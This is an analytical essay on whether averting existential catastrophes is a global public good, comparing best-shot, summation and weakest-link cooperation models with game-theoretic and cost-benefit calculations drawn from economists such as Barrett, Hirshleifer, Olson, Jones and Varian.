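# Existential risks as public goods: how much cooperation does averting a catastrophe require?

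## The proposal and the terms it borrows from economics

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an event short of extinction that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. A collision with a very large asteroid is the usual example. If somebody deflects the asteroid, everyone on Earth benefits, including those who contributed nothing. Economists call such a benefit a public good. They have studied for decades when people pay for public goods, so their work looks like a sensible place to start in asking how many countries have to cooperate to avert an existential risk.

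Ben Harack proposed sorting existential risks by how much cooperation between countries it takes to avert them, using three classes borrowed from economics. He made the proposal in July 2016 in *Cooperate or perish*, a short post on Vision of Earth, a website about energy, governance and humanity's long-term future.

A single country can supply a best-shot good for everybody. Harack's example is asteroid deflection, because if one nation protects the Earth, the whole world survives. A summation good comes from the combined action of all actors. His examples are greenhouse gases and the ozone layer, where many countries need to work together. A weakest-link good needs the active participation of every member. His example is biological weapons research. Research inside one country could create an existential risk, so every country would have to outlaw certain kinds of it.

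Harack thinks that artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and biotechnology may each lead to weakest-link risks, and that humanity may face one or more of these risks within decades. He thinks it should start preparing now, because global cooperation on that scale is an enormous challenge.

He counts countries rather than companies or individuals because countries are the most powerful level of government and the ones that change and enforce laws, complete very large projects and conduct diplomacy. He suggests picturing them as a small community of about two hundred "superbeings" trying to look after themselves.

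The post is only a few paragraphs long and is imprecise in places. Harack offers the classification as a way to quantify the danger of a risk, but at best it measures how hard the risk is to avert. An asteroid that one country could deflect is no less deadly than a virus that all countries would have to guard against, and the number of countries needed doesn't affect how likely either is. In a companion post on Vision of Earth two weeks later, Harack wrote that success against existential risks will almost certainly require deep cooperation among all countries, which is hard to reconcile with his asteroid example.

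The more serious problem is that Harack changes how many actors must cooperate. By his definition, a weakest-link good needs the effort of every member, which means about two hundred countries, but for AI and the other new technologies he asks only for "the active participation of every major player". The term "minimum coalition" here means the smallest group of actors whose efforts are enough to avert a catastrophe. If only six countries can build some dangerous technology, the minimum coalition is those six, and the other hundred and ninety don't need to cooperate. If any country with a decent university can build it, the coalition is most of the world. Harack's argument about new technologies depends heavily on which of these is true, and we can't tell that from the label "weakest-link".

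### Public goods and free riding

Harack describes a public good as something that benefits all members of a society. Economists define it more narrowly, as a good that is non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can stop others from using it). Scott Barrett, an economist who works on international cooperation, uses star-gazing as an example in the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person's enjoyment of a meteor shower takes nothing away from anyone else's, and less stray light over a town gives everyone there a better view.

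Non-excludability is the property that causes trouble, because it allows free riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others. Whiteside (2009), in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, gives the example of a lighthouse. Its lamp guides every ship that passes, so a shipowner who expects somebody else to pay for it has no selfish reason to contribute. The other shipowners can reason the same way, so they may all end up with too little light or none.

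Within a country, the state solves the problem by compulsion. National defence is a public good, and Barrett points out that citizens who evade the taxes that pay for it, or dodge the draft, risk fines or jail. A global public good benefits people in all or nearly all countries, and nobody has such powers at that level. The United Nations can't levy taxes, and countries join treaties only if they want to. Any arrangement between countries therefore has to give its members a reason to stick to it.

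Global public goods are still sometimes produced. One example is the knowledge of how to make polio vaccine. Researchers in the United States developed two vaccines for American patients, with money from an American charity, and people all over the world now use them. Barrett argues that "There is not one transnational public good problem but many", because the incentives differ so much from case to case.

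Averting extinction seems to meet the definition of a public good, at least when the catastrophe would kill everyone. One person's survival doesn't use up another's, and a country that deflected an asteroid couldn't limit the protection to its allies.

### Barrett's five classes

Harack's three classes go back to Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Economists had traditionally assumed that the available amount of a public good was the sum of what each person contributed. Hirshleifer pointed out other possibilities of practical importance, including that the amount equals the smallest contribution (weakest-link) or the largest (best-shot). He was writing about public goods in general, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the connection to extinction in a 2002 paper on existential risks, calling reductions in them global public goods. Alongside Hirshleifer, Harack cites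 a later article by Barrett, "The Problem of Averting Global Catastrophe", in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*. Harack's footnote dates the article to 2005, but Barrett, in his CV, and Baum (2011), in a bibliography of research on global catastrophes, both date it to 2006.

In 2007 came Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, in which the three classes grew to five. AI Impacts (2016), a group that researches the future of AI, reprinted his summary table a month after Harack's post. This is a shortened version, with Barrett's own names for the classes in brackets where they differ from Harack's:

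| Class | Supply depends on | Some of Barrett's examples | Must countries share the cost? | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot (single best effort) | The single best effort, by one country or a group | Asteroid defence, knowledge, peacekeeping | Yes, when a group provides the good | Not normally |
| Weakest-link | The weakest individual effort | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | In some cases | Yes, except where coordination is enough |
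| Summation (aggregate effort) | The total effort of all countries | Slowing climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes, with industrialised countries helping developing ones | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, bans on nuclear testing and on biotechnology research | No | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time, for oil tankers and for cars | No | No, though enough countries have to take part |

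Harack left out the last two classes, which affects his main example, a ban on dangerous biological research. He treats the ban as a weakest-link good, whereas Barrett puts bans on biotechnology research under mutual restraint, alongside the non-use of nuclear weapons. Under either label one country can spoil the result for everyone, but the labels suggest different remedies. A country that fails to eradicate a disease may be too poor to run the vaccination campaign, in which case money helps. A country that runs a secret weapons programme wants the weapon, so other governments would have to change its mind or make the programme not worth continuing.

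The same thing happens with AI. AI Impacts applied Barrett's classes to a world in which governments lead the development of superintelligent systems, and did not mention the weakest-link class. It treats the technical work of making such a system safe, taken in isolation, as a best-shot good, since one successful solution would serve everyone, and keeping governments from seizing the benefits for themselves as a matter of mutual restraint. Both AI Impacts and Harack had little evidence to work with in 2016, and their answers aren't strictly incompatible, because they address different parts of the problem. But two careful readers of Barrett put the same technology in different classes within five weeks of each other, so a risk's class is evidently not obvious from the risk itself.

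Part of the reason is that the five classes don't lie on one scale. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, describes a spectrum from goods that need one country to goods that need all of them. Best-shot goods are at one end and weakest-link goods at the other. Summation goods fall in between because they don't need every country. Monaco and Montenegro, for example, emit too little greenhouse gas for their cooperation to matter. Mutual restraint and coordination don't fit on this spectrum, since a group of any size can refrain from something or agree on a standard.

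In his 2006 chapter, which he wrote while working on the book, Barrett treated two questions separately. He first asked how separate efforts combine, and gave Hirshleifer's three answers. He then asked what incentives countries have, and described some goods that one country will supply alone, some that require cooperation but no enforcement, and some that require both. Protecting the ozone layer appears under both questions. It is a summation good, because only total emissions count. It is also his example of countries gaining by mutual restraint, because each would like the others to give up ozone-destroying chemicals while it goes on using some. The table of five classes can record only one of these facts, because the ozone layer has to go in a single column.

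### Three questions about cooperation

In 2018 Harack wrote on Vision of Earth that while he and his colleagues were working on a paper about global governance, they kept running into the question of why countries don't cooperate more. His 2016 classification could not be used to answer it. The question "How much cooperation does it take?" has at least three meanings, only one of which is how many countries must cooperate.

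**How many must act?** The size of the minimum coalition depends mostly on physics, engineering and which countries have the necessary resources, and it would be the same even if every government were willing to cooperate. Deflecting an asteroid may take only one country. Eradicating a disease takes every country where the disease could persist. For climate change there is no fixed number, because it depends on how much each country emits. A commentary in Resources, written just after the 2007 Bali climate conference, attributed no more than a quarter of the problem each to the United States and China, so even the two largest emitters together could not have solved it.

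**Would each of them act if the others did?** Barrett's treatment of disease eradication shows why this is a separate question. Every country has to eliminate the disease at home, so the minimum coalition is the same whatever the incentives are. If the last country gains by eliminating the disease once all the others have, because it can then stop vaccinating, the countries face a coordination problem. Each wants to do its part provided the others do theirs, and mainly needs confidence that they will. If elimination is so expensive that the last country would rather not do it, even though all countries would be better off if they all did, they face an enforcement problem. Each country then gains by defecting even when all the others do their part, which game theorists call the prisoners' dilemma.

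The prospect of a catastrophe does not always turn an enforcement problem into a coordination problem. In *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, Barrett (2016) used simple game theory to identify circumstances in which rational players act in ways that guarantee a catastrophe they would collectively gain by avoiding.

A smaller coalition also does not mean more willing members. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, argued that free riding should be least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods. With a weakest-link good, nobody can make up for your shortfall, so if you slack you lose out along with everyone else. With a best-shot good, your effort is wasted if somebody else has already made a bigger one. Their experiments strongly confirmed the prediction. The players were individuals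 who moved in turn, which is quite different from two hundred governments, but the result should worry anyone who ranks risks by how many participants must cooperate, because the class Harack ranks hardest is the one in which the temptation to free ride is weakest.

Free riding on a best-shot good does no harm to the supply as long as one country pays. Barrett gives a condition for when that will happen. Take a good that either exists or doesn't, such as a vaccine, and let *C* be its cost. Rank the *N* countries by how much they would benefit, so that *B*₁ is the benefit to the country that gains most, *B*₂ the benefit to the next, and so on. If

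*B*₁ > *C*,

the first country comes out ahead even if it pays the entire bill, and the world will probably get the good. Barrett thinks the polio vaccines met this condition, with the United States as the first country. But it may also be that

*B*₁ + *B*₂ + … + *B*ₙ > *C* > *B*₁.

Some goods are worth their cost to the world as a whole but not to any single country. Barrett's examples are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an international fusion energy project. One country could in principle build either alone, but the cost to it would probably exceed the benefit. He expects that countries will usually supply such goods, provided they coordinate their contributions.

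How much countries must negotiate, pay and enforce depends on the problem. Sometimes they need to do very little of any of these. Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967 to reduce accidents, and it didn't need a treaty. International air travel requires more negotiation because pilots and controllers need a shared language, but once the rule exists, pilots have no reason to break it. Protecting the ozone layer required negotiation, payment and enforcement. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, amended it to compensate developing countries for the cost of complying, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

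Even deflecting an asteroid may require some cooperation. According to the commentary in Resources, a single country would have reason enough to deflect the asteroid by itself, and "International cooperation would not even be needed". According to Barrett's table, however, in many cases best-shot goods in general still require countries to agree on what should be done and who should pay.

Harack's claim about AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology answers the first question, though Harack sometimes says every country and sometimes every major player, and it leaves the second open. If a government would want to stop a dangerous line of research once it was convinced that all its rivals had stopped, the work ahead is mostly verification and reassurance. If it would instead see an opportunity to get ahead, the same number of countries would need a ban with penalties they were prepared to impose.

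## Is averting extinction a public good, and would countries pay too little for it?

When Bostrom called reductions in existential risk global public goods in 2002, he added that the market may undersupply them for that reason. The same argument applies to governments, and it goes like this:

1. Survival is non-rival.
2. Survival is non-excludable, so whoever prevents extinction prevents it for everybody.
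3. A country deciding how much to spend on prevention therefore counts only its own share of the benefit.
4. So the world spends too little.

Survival is almost perfectly non-rival, since one country's benefit from it doesn't reduce another's. Money for prevention is limited, but so is money for a lighthouse, and the light is still a public good. Non-excludability has some real exceptions. It is also harder than it looks to show that the world spends too little on prevention, because a single country's share of the benefit can be enormous.

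### Bunkers, vaccines and the commons

Preventing a catastrophe and surviving one are different goods. Suppose an engineered virus is about to kill everyone who isn't in a sealed bunker. A place in the bunker is a private good, because the owner can refuse entry and each person who takes a place leaves one fewer for others. If the bunker works, humanity avoids extinction, but nearly everybody dies. Taxpayers who paid for the bunker but have no place in it get nothing, unless they care about humanity continuing without them. Similarly, a settlement on another planet might keep the species going, but its owners would decide who lives there.

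Bunkers can also weaken prevention. A government that trusts its own shelters has less to lose from the virus, so it has less reason to pay for the laboratory security that would protect everyone.

Vaccines are only partly a public good. Doses are rival, and the country that makes them can serve its own citizens first or charge others for them. But the knowledge of how to make them is non-rival, as with polio, and once vaccination ends an outbreak, people who never had a dose are safer too. Whether protection is a public good therefore depends on the kind of protection. Deflecting an asteroid and preventing the release of a virus are public goods, but a place in a refuge is not.

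Humanity's survival is non-rival, because one person can benefit from it without leaving less for others. By that standard, existential risk is not a tragedy of the commons, though people who worry about it sometimes call it one. In the standard example, herders share a pasture, and each gains by adding animals until the grass is gone. Grass is rival, because what one cow eats another can't. The label also suggests the wrong remedy. The usual cure for overgrazing is to give somebody the power to limit access to the pasture, but nobody can limit access to humanity's survival.

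The label fits better if the shared resource is the amount of risk the world will tolerate. Suppose governments agree that their laboratories' combined chance of releasing a pandemic virus must stay below one in a thousand a year. Each risky experiment in one country then leaves less room for experiments elsewhere. This is still a public goods problem, because a country that gives up a risky experiment makes everyone safer but bears the loss alone.

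A more important difference is that a country that pays alone to prevent extinction may still gain far more than it spends if the effort succeeds, while a herder who holds back alone is left with fewer animals and a ruined pasture. The country would do even better if somebody else paid, so it still has a reason to free ride, but its worst option is to let the catastrophe happen.

### How much prevention is enough?

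"Too little" needs a standard, and economists use one that Paul Samuelson published in 1954. Let *M* be the amount of effort that goes into prevention, *b*₁(*M*) the benefit to country 1 of one more unit of it, *b*₂(*M*) the benefit to country 2, and so on, and let *c*(*M*) be the cost of that unit. The amount is efficient when

*b*₁(*M*) + *b*₂(*M*) + … + *b*ₙ(*M*) = *c*(*M*).

The benefits add up because all the countries enjoy the same unit. Unlike a public good, a loaf of bread benefits only its buyer, who can sensibly compare its price with what it is worth to them alone. A country that decides about prevention this way stops when its own *b*(*M*) equals *c*(*M*), even though another unit would still be worth more to the world than it costs.

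The gap grows with the number of beneficiaries. Olson (2008) illustrates this in *Collective Action* with groups of identical members. Someone in a group of ten gets a tenth of the benefit of acting for the group, while someone in a group of a million gets a millionth and so has almost no incentive to act.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, applied this reasoning to extinction in the Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania in May 2026, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction*. He writes the gap as

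MSB(*M*) > MPB(*M*),

where *M* is again the effort to reduce the risk, and the two sides are its marginal social benefit and its marginal private benefit. He gives five reasons for the gap:

- Future people have the most at stake and no say.
- Countries free ride on one another.
- Companies and governments gain more from dangerous capabilities than from safeguards, because the benefits of safeguards spill over to rivals.
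- The risks have no long record from which to estimate them.
- Politicians get little credit for a disaster that didn't happen.

Only one of Leigh's five reasons is free riding between countries. A treaty that made every country pay its share would not by itself supply the missing data or change what politicians are rewarded for.

### When one country gains by paying alone

The inequality implies that a country acting for itself will do less than is best for the world, but not how much less. For extinction, the size of the shortfall can be surprising.

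Suppose a programme costs $100 billion and lowers the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage point, or one chance in a thousand. To compare the cost with the reduction in risk, we need a price for small risks. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people pay to avoid small chances of death. If a thousand people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American government agencies use values of about $10 million.

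At $10 million per statistical life, the programme is worth $10,000 to each person it protects. The table also shows a second programme that costs the same $100 billion but is a hundredth as effective.

| Reduction in extinction risk, for $100 billion | Worth to a country of 5 million | Worth to a country of 340 million | Worth to a world of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage point | $50 billion | $3.4 trillion | $80 trillion |
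| 0.001 percentage point | $0.5 billion | $34 billion | $800 billion |

The world figures are too high because they apply an American value of life to countries where people have far less to spend. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two countries. The larger one, which has about the population of the United States, gets back 34 times what it pays for the first programme even if nobody else contributes, while the smaller one would lose $50 billion by paying alone.

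In his 1965 book, *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson called a group "privileged" if the good is worth more than its full cost to at least one member, which is Barrett's condition *B*₁ > *C*. Such a group shares the cost unevenly. In Olson's account, the member with the largest demand buys as much of the good as it wants, and the others, who then have that amount for free, see no reason to add to it. He calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

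High stakes therefore weaken the claim that the world spends too little, but they don't refute it. The world would gain eight times what the second programme in the table costs, but the large country would gain only a third of the cost, so it would turn the programme down. It funds only the programmes that are worth their cost to it alone, and leaves out those that are worth their cost only to a group of countries.

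Small countries can form such a group without waiting for the whole world. Three countries of five million people would gain by splitting the cost of the first programme, since it is worth $150 billion to them together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, some subgroup, perhaps much smaller than the whole, would probably benefit even if only its own members contributed. But the subgroup then has its own collective action problem. So do several large countries that could each afford to pay alone, because each would prefer that another pay.

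How realistic is $100 billion for a tenth of a percentage point? In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones models a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction from AI. If *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

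Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones starts with numbers he considers low: an effectiveness of 0.01, a 1% risk, and a remaining life worth 180 times a year's consumption. These imply spending about 1.8% of GDP. In the full model, he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year for a decade is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers. The exceptions are mostly cases in which the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. The average across his simulations is above 8% of GDP. None of these results count future generations.

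Some of these figures don't fit together well in the March 2025 draft. In Jones's baseline case, the best share of GDP to spend is 15.8%. Over ten years that adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, yet he values removing all the avoidable risk at only 0.6 years of GDP. He also assumes that the total risk is 1%, that half of it is avoidable, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove only half of the avoidable part. At that rate, the United States would have to spend roughly $29 trillion to reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, or nearly $12 trillion to reduce it by a tenth of a point. It would lose by paying that alone, although the world would still gain if lives are valued at the same amount. Whether a large country has reason to act alone therefore depends heavily on how much its spending would reduce the risk, and nobody has good figures for that.

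Jones notes that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also found that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending with no weight on future people. They considered a package of American programmes against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over ten years. They assumed that it would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage point. Using a low value of life, $7 million, and a high discount rate, 7% a year, they valued this reduction at $646 billion to the United States alone. At $1 trillion, the package would no longer be worth it for the United States alone, but it would be for a coalition that shared the bill. The weakest part of the analysis is the assumed size of the risk reduction, which they defend as a low bar but don't derive.

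If Shulman and Thornley are even roughly right, free riding between countries can't be the main reason why the United States spends so little. It spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and by their estimate it would gain from spending far more even if every other government did nothing. The causes are more likely to be domestic. An official who tightens controls on dangerous pathogens succeeds if nothing happens, which is hard to show to voters. Leigh argues that a voter gains very little personally from learning about these risks, because one person has so little influence over them. This is Olson's problem among citizens rather than countries, and a treaty would not solve it.

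Averting each of several catastrophes can also be worthwhile on its own even when averting all of them would cost too much. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives a simple example in which two disasters would each halve future consumption. People would give up to 40% of their consumption to avert one while the other remains, but only up to 60% to avert both, because each further cut in consumption reduces their welfare more. If averting each disaster costs 35%, each looks worth averting separately, but the best policy is to avert only one. A government that can afford to protect against one risk without other countries' help therefore can't assume it could do the same for five more.

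### Beneficiaries who can't pay

The sums so far include only people alive now. If later generations count too, the left side of Samuelson's condition becomes much larger, while the cost stays the same. Leigh points out that future people can't vote, bargain, buy insurance or compensate us for protecting them. They aren't free riding, since they have no opportunity to pay. Governments could borrow and leave later taxpayers to repay the debt, but people alive today would still have to supply the work and materials.

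Even if all two hundred countries agreed to spend exactly what prevention is worth to their present citizens, they would leave out future people, who are most of those who could benefit. Adding more countries to an agreement wouldn't fix this, because future people have no government to sign on their behalf.

Whether this is a failure depends on a dispute in ethics. The total view holds that the total amount of wellbeing matters, so extinction destroys the value of every good life that would have followed. The person-affecting view holds that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist aren't worse off. On that view, extinction is terrible only for the eight billion people who die. Someone who holds it can accept everything about national shares and still deny that future generations are a reason to spend more.

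People who count future lives have to decide how much to discount them. Economists often discount future income by 3% to 5% a year. Leigh objects to discounting lives in the same way because, at 5%, one life today would be worth more than eight billion lives five hundred years from now.

Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should give future people as much weight as present citizens are willing to pay for. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year each, that would raise $1.65 billion a year for projects such as refuges, which do little for people alive now but might let a few survivors rebuild. A refuge is a private good for the people inside it, but it could also be the most valuable thing anyone builds for later generations. The proposal wouldn't satisfy someone who holds the total view, because people who get little from the spending would still decide how much to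 pay.

### Does fear of extinction make people less willing to prevent it?

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that governments may spend less on preventing extinction as they come to take the danger seriously. People who think the world may end soon have less reason to save for later, so they become more impatient and less willing to invest in prevention, whose benefits come later.

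In each period of the model, say a year, humanity goes extinct with a fixed probability *h*, and each person dies of other causes with a fixed probability *m*, regardless of age. People have no other reason to care less about the future. A selfish person therefore multiplies the value of consumption by (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*) for each year of delay. In a population of constant size, a person who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves multiplies it by (1 − *h*) alone, because births make up for deaths from other causes but not for extinction. If such a person's estimate of *h* rises from zero to 1% a year, a benefit fifty years away falls to about 60% of its former value.

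That much follows from the assumptions, but the conclusion about prevention doesn't, because nobody in the model can spend anything on prevention. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believe a measure will lower the risk, they may approve it and revise their estimate of the risk back down. But people normally pay for prevention because they think it will work, so the exception covers most of the cases that matter.

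Under the same assumptions, the paradox holds for measures that only halve a permanent risk, but not for measures that bring the risk down to a given low level, however high it was before. If wellbeing is the same every year and the annual risk is *h*, the whole future is worth 1/*h* years of present wellbeing in the model. That is 100 years if the risk is 1%, and 10 years if it is 10%. Halving the risk permanently adds 100 years in the safer world and only 10 in the more dangerous one, so greater danger makes this measure less valuable. But a measure that permanently brings the risk down to 0.1% makes the future worth 1,000 years in either world, which adds 900 years in the safer one and 990 in the more dangerous one.

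The assumption of constant risk therefore matters most, and it is doubtful. Jones, for example, treats the danger from AI as a single risk over the next decade or so. If humanity survives it, a long future may follow, and impatience only slightly reduces the value of surviving. The assumption that a child and a ninety-year-old are equally likely to die is false, but it matters less, because individual deaths don't affect the calculation for people who care about their descendants as much as themselves.

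Growiec and Prettner don't test whether people behave this way. The nearest evidence is from Covid-19, and it is mixed at best. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, which doesn't suggest that society stopped caring about the future when it learned of the danger. But the pandemic was short and most people expected to survive it. Theory is also divided about other kinds of danger. Martin and Pindyck find that people will usually pay more to avert one disaster if they also face another, because they expect to be poorer and so value what they have left more. Unlike extinction, though, the disasters they study leave survivors who can benefit from the money.

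*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay at least 70% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The calculation assumes that the planner is certain the payment will remove the risk and doesn't have to consider whether anyone else will pay.

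## How separate efforts combine: the largest, the sum and the smallest

Real governments do have to consider whether anyone else will pay. Another country's payment can make yours redundant, it can simply add to yours, or yours can be worthless without it. Hirshleifer's three rules cover these cases. Let *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ be what *n* countries contribute, and let *X* be the amount of protection that all of them get:

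- Best-shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)
- Summation: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- Weakest-link: *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

If three countries contribute 1, 2 and 4, everyone gets 4 under best-shot, 7 under summation and 1 under weakest-link.

In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks retells Hirshleifer's main example of the weakest-link rule, a low-lying island called Anarchia where each owner maintains the dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch of dike and floods the whole island, so any height an owner adds above that level is wasted.

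Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link rule tends to arise where every individual can veto the total, as with the links of a chain. The best-shot rule tends to arise where the community needs one overwhelmingly important success and anyone's effort might achieve it.

### Three countries, three rules

Suppose a catastrophe threatens three countries. Each can pay either 4 or nothing towards averting it, and full protection is worth 10 to each.

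Under best-shot, one payment protects everybody. The country that pays nets 10 − 4 = 6, and the other two net 10. Each would rather pay than suffer the catastrophe, but would prefer that another country pay. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no country can do better by changing only its own choice. There are three stable outcomes, one for each possible payer. Nothing in the situation determines which country will pay, so if the governments can't agree on a payer, each has to guess what the others will do.

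Suppose each country independently fails to pay with probability *q*. A government will only leave the matter to chance if paying and not paying are equally good for it. Paying gives 6 for certain. Not paying gives 10 unless both of the others also fail to pay, which happens with probability *q*². So

6 = 10(1 − *q*²),

which makes *q*² equal to 4/10, and *q* about 63%. The probability that nobody pays is *q*³ = (4/10)^(3/2), or about 25%. The catastrophe goes ahead a quarter of the time, although any one of the three would gain by averting it alone.

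The same steps work for *n* countries, a cost *c* and a benefit *b*. Indifference requires *b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹), so *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*, and the probability that nobody pays is

*q*ⁿ = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

With a cost of 4 and a benefit of 10, the chance that no country pays is 16% for two countries, 25% for three and almost 40% for a very large number. Each additional country might pay, but its presence makes all the others less likely to. Governments don't actually decide at random, but the calculation describes what happens when they are all in the same position and have no way to settle which of them should pay.

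In the summation case, each payment of 4 buys a third of full protection, which is worth 3.33 to each country, or 10 to the three together. A country that pays spends 4 to get 3.33, so paying leaves it 0.67 worse off whatever the others do. The result is a prisoners' dilemma in which nobody pays and each country gets 0, although each would get 6 if all three paid.

In the weakest-link case, nobody is protected unless all three countries pay. If the other two are paying, a country that drops out saves 4 but loses 10, so it is stable for all three to pay. If the other two aren't paying, a country that pays loses 4 and gains nothing, so it is also stable for none to pay. A country will pay only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that both others will, because 10 times that chance must be at least 4. If it treats their decisions as independent, it must think each is at least about 63%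 likely to pay.

The United Nations has 193 members. If all of them had to contribute, each would still need to be at least 40% confident that the other 192 would all do so. If they acted independently, that would mean being about 99.5% confident in each one. But if governments tend to comply together or not at all, for example because they are all waiting to see whether a treaty takes hold, 40% confidence in the treaty is enough.

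### Raising the stakes

A benefit of 10 for a cost of 4 is too small to represent averting an existential catastrophe, so the table repeats the calculations with a benefit of 4,000 and the same cost. In the summation row, each payment provides an equal share of full protection, which is a third with three countries and 1/193 with all 193.

| | 3 countries, benefit 10 | 3 countries, benefit 4,000 | 193 countries, benefit 10 | 193 countries, benefit 4,000 |
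|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot: chance that nobody pays | 25% | 0.003% | 40% | 0.1% |
| Summation: return to a country that pays 4 | 3.33 | 1,333 | 0.05 | 20.7 |
| Weakest-link: trust needed in each other country | 63% | 3% | 99.5% | 96.5% |

The summation problem disappears. Even among 193 countries, a payment of 4 returns more than 20 to the country that makes it, so every country pays voluntarily. The best-shot problem nearly disappears, but the remaining one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is enough to justify meeting to decide who pays. Some money is also wasted, because with three countries each pays about 97% of the time and they make 2.9 payments on average when only one is needed.

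For weakest-link goods, high stakes help much less when there are many countries. The trust needed in each country falls only from 99.5% to 96.5%. A government that trusts each of 192 others at 96.5% should expect all of them to contribute only about one time in a thousand. Contributing is still rational because the benefit is so large, but the effort will almost certainly fail. For a 90% chance of success, each of the 193 countries would have to be about 99.95% reliable. A larger benefit can make each country more likely to be that reliable, but it can't reduce the reliability required.

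### Where too little gets supplied

Hirshleifer compared how far voluntary supply falls short of what would be best for the group under each rule. He found the shortfall considerably smaller under weakest-link than under summation, and larger under best-shot. The temptation to free ride follows the same order. He used the weakest-link result to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. When a community's survival may depend on every person doing their duty, doing it is mostly in each person's own interest.

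The three-country example agrees with him about weakest-link, but it makes summation look worse than best-shot. Part of the reason is that full protection costs 12 there under summation and only 4 under best-shot. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, offers a fairer comparison. He was writing about teams who keep computer systems running, but nothing in the mathematics is specific to computers. Person *i* chooses an effort *x*ᵢ at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit. The system works with probability *P*(*X*), where *X* follows one of the three rules, and person *i* gets *v*ᵢ if it does. The payoff is

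*v*ᵢ*P*(*X*) − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

Under summation, whoever has the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies all the effort and everybody else free rides, much as in Olson's result. The same thing happens under best-shot, so the shortfall is the same, and Hirshleifer's claim that best-shot is worse doesn't hold in this model. His claim probably holds only where several people would contribute under summation, because all but the largest of those contributions would be useless under best-shot.

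Suppose three countries would each gain a benefit of 10 from averting the catastrophe, and each unit of effort costs 1. Let the remaining risk be *e*^(−*X*), so that each unit of *X* removes about 63% of the risk that is left. A country acting for itself stops when the risk is down to 10%, because further effort would cost more than it is worth. Under summation and best-shot, the three together would want the risk down to 3.3%, since each unit benefits all of them and only one has to provide it. Under weakest-link, each unit of *X* requires a unit of effort from all three, so the group's cost triples along with its benefit and the best level for the group is also 10%. Each country will therefore choose that level without an agreement, provided it is confident that the others will too. Varian shows that this holds for any number of identical participants.

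Raising the benefit to 4,000 doesn't close the gap under the other two rules. A country acting alone would reduce the risk to 0.025%, while the three together would choose 0.008%, still a third of that. The summation problem disappeared earlier only because protection was complete once all three had contributed. If more effort always adds a little more safety, higher stakes reduce the remaining risk but leave it three times as high as the countries would choose together. The incentives are different again if contributions have to reach a threshold before they do any good.

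The weakest-link result depends on the countries being alike. Suppose effort costs 1 per unit in two of them and 4 in the third. The third stops when the risk is 40%, and the others have no reason to go further. For the group, a unit from all three costs 6 and is worth 30, so the best level of risk is 20%. Under summation and best-shot, a low-cost country does the work and leaves the risk at 10% when 3.3% would be best. The shortfall is 20 percentage points under weakest-link and less than 7 under the other two rules. Hirshleifer recognised this in a 1985 note correcting one of his diagrams, where he put the equilibrium at the effort the less willing party prefers and the efficient point somewhere between the two parties' preferences.

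More countries make this worse, because the least willing of 193 countries is likely to be less willing than the least willing of three. Varian finds that as people with different costs join, a system becomes less reliable if it depends on the smallest effort and more reliable if it depends on the sum of efforts. So Hirshleifer's finding is good evidence about the temptation to free-ride, but much weaker evidence about how safe the world will be.

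### Who moves first

So far the countries have all chosen at the same time. If they instead move in turn, and each can see what the earlier ones did, the best-shot failures disappear. The first country refuses to pay, and so does the second. The third must then choose between paying 4 and losing 10, so it pays for everyone, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 25% to zero. Every government therefore wants to be the first to rule out paying, but if they all rule it out at once, they are again choosing simultaneously and risk catastrophe.

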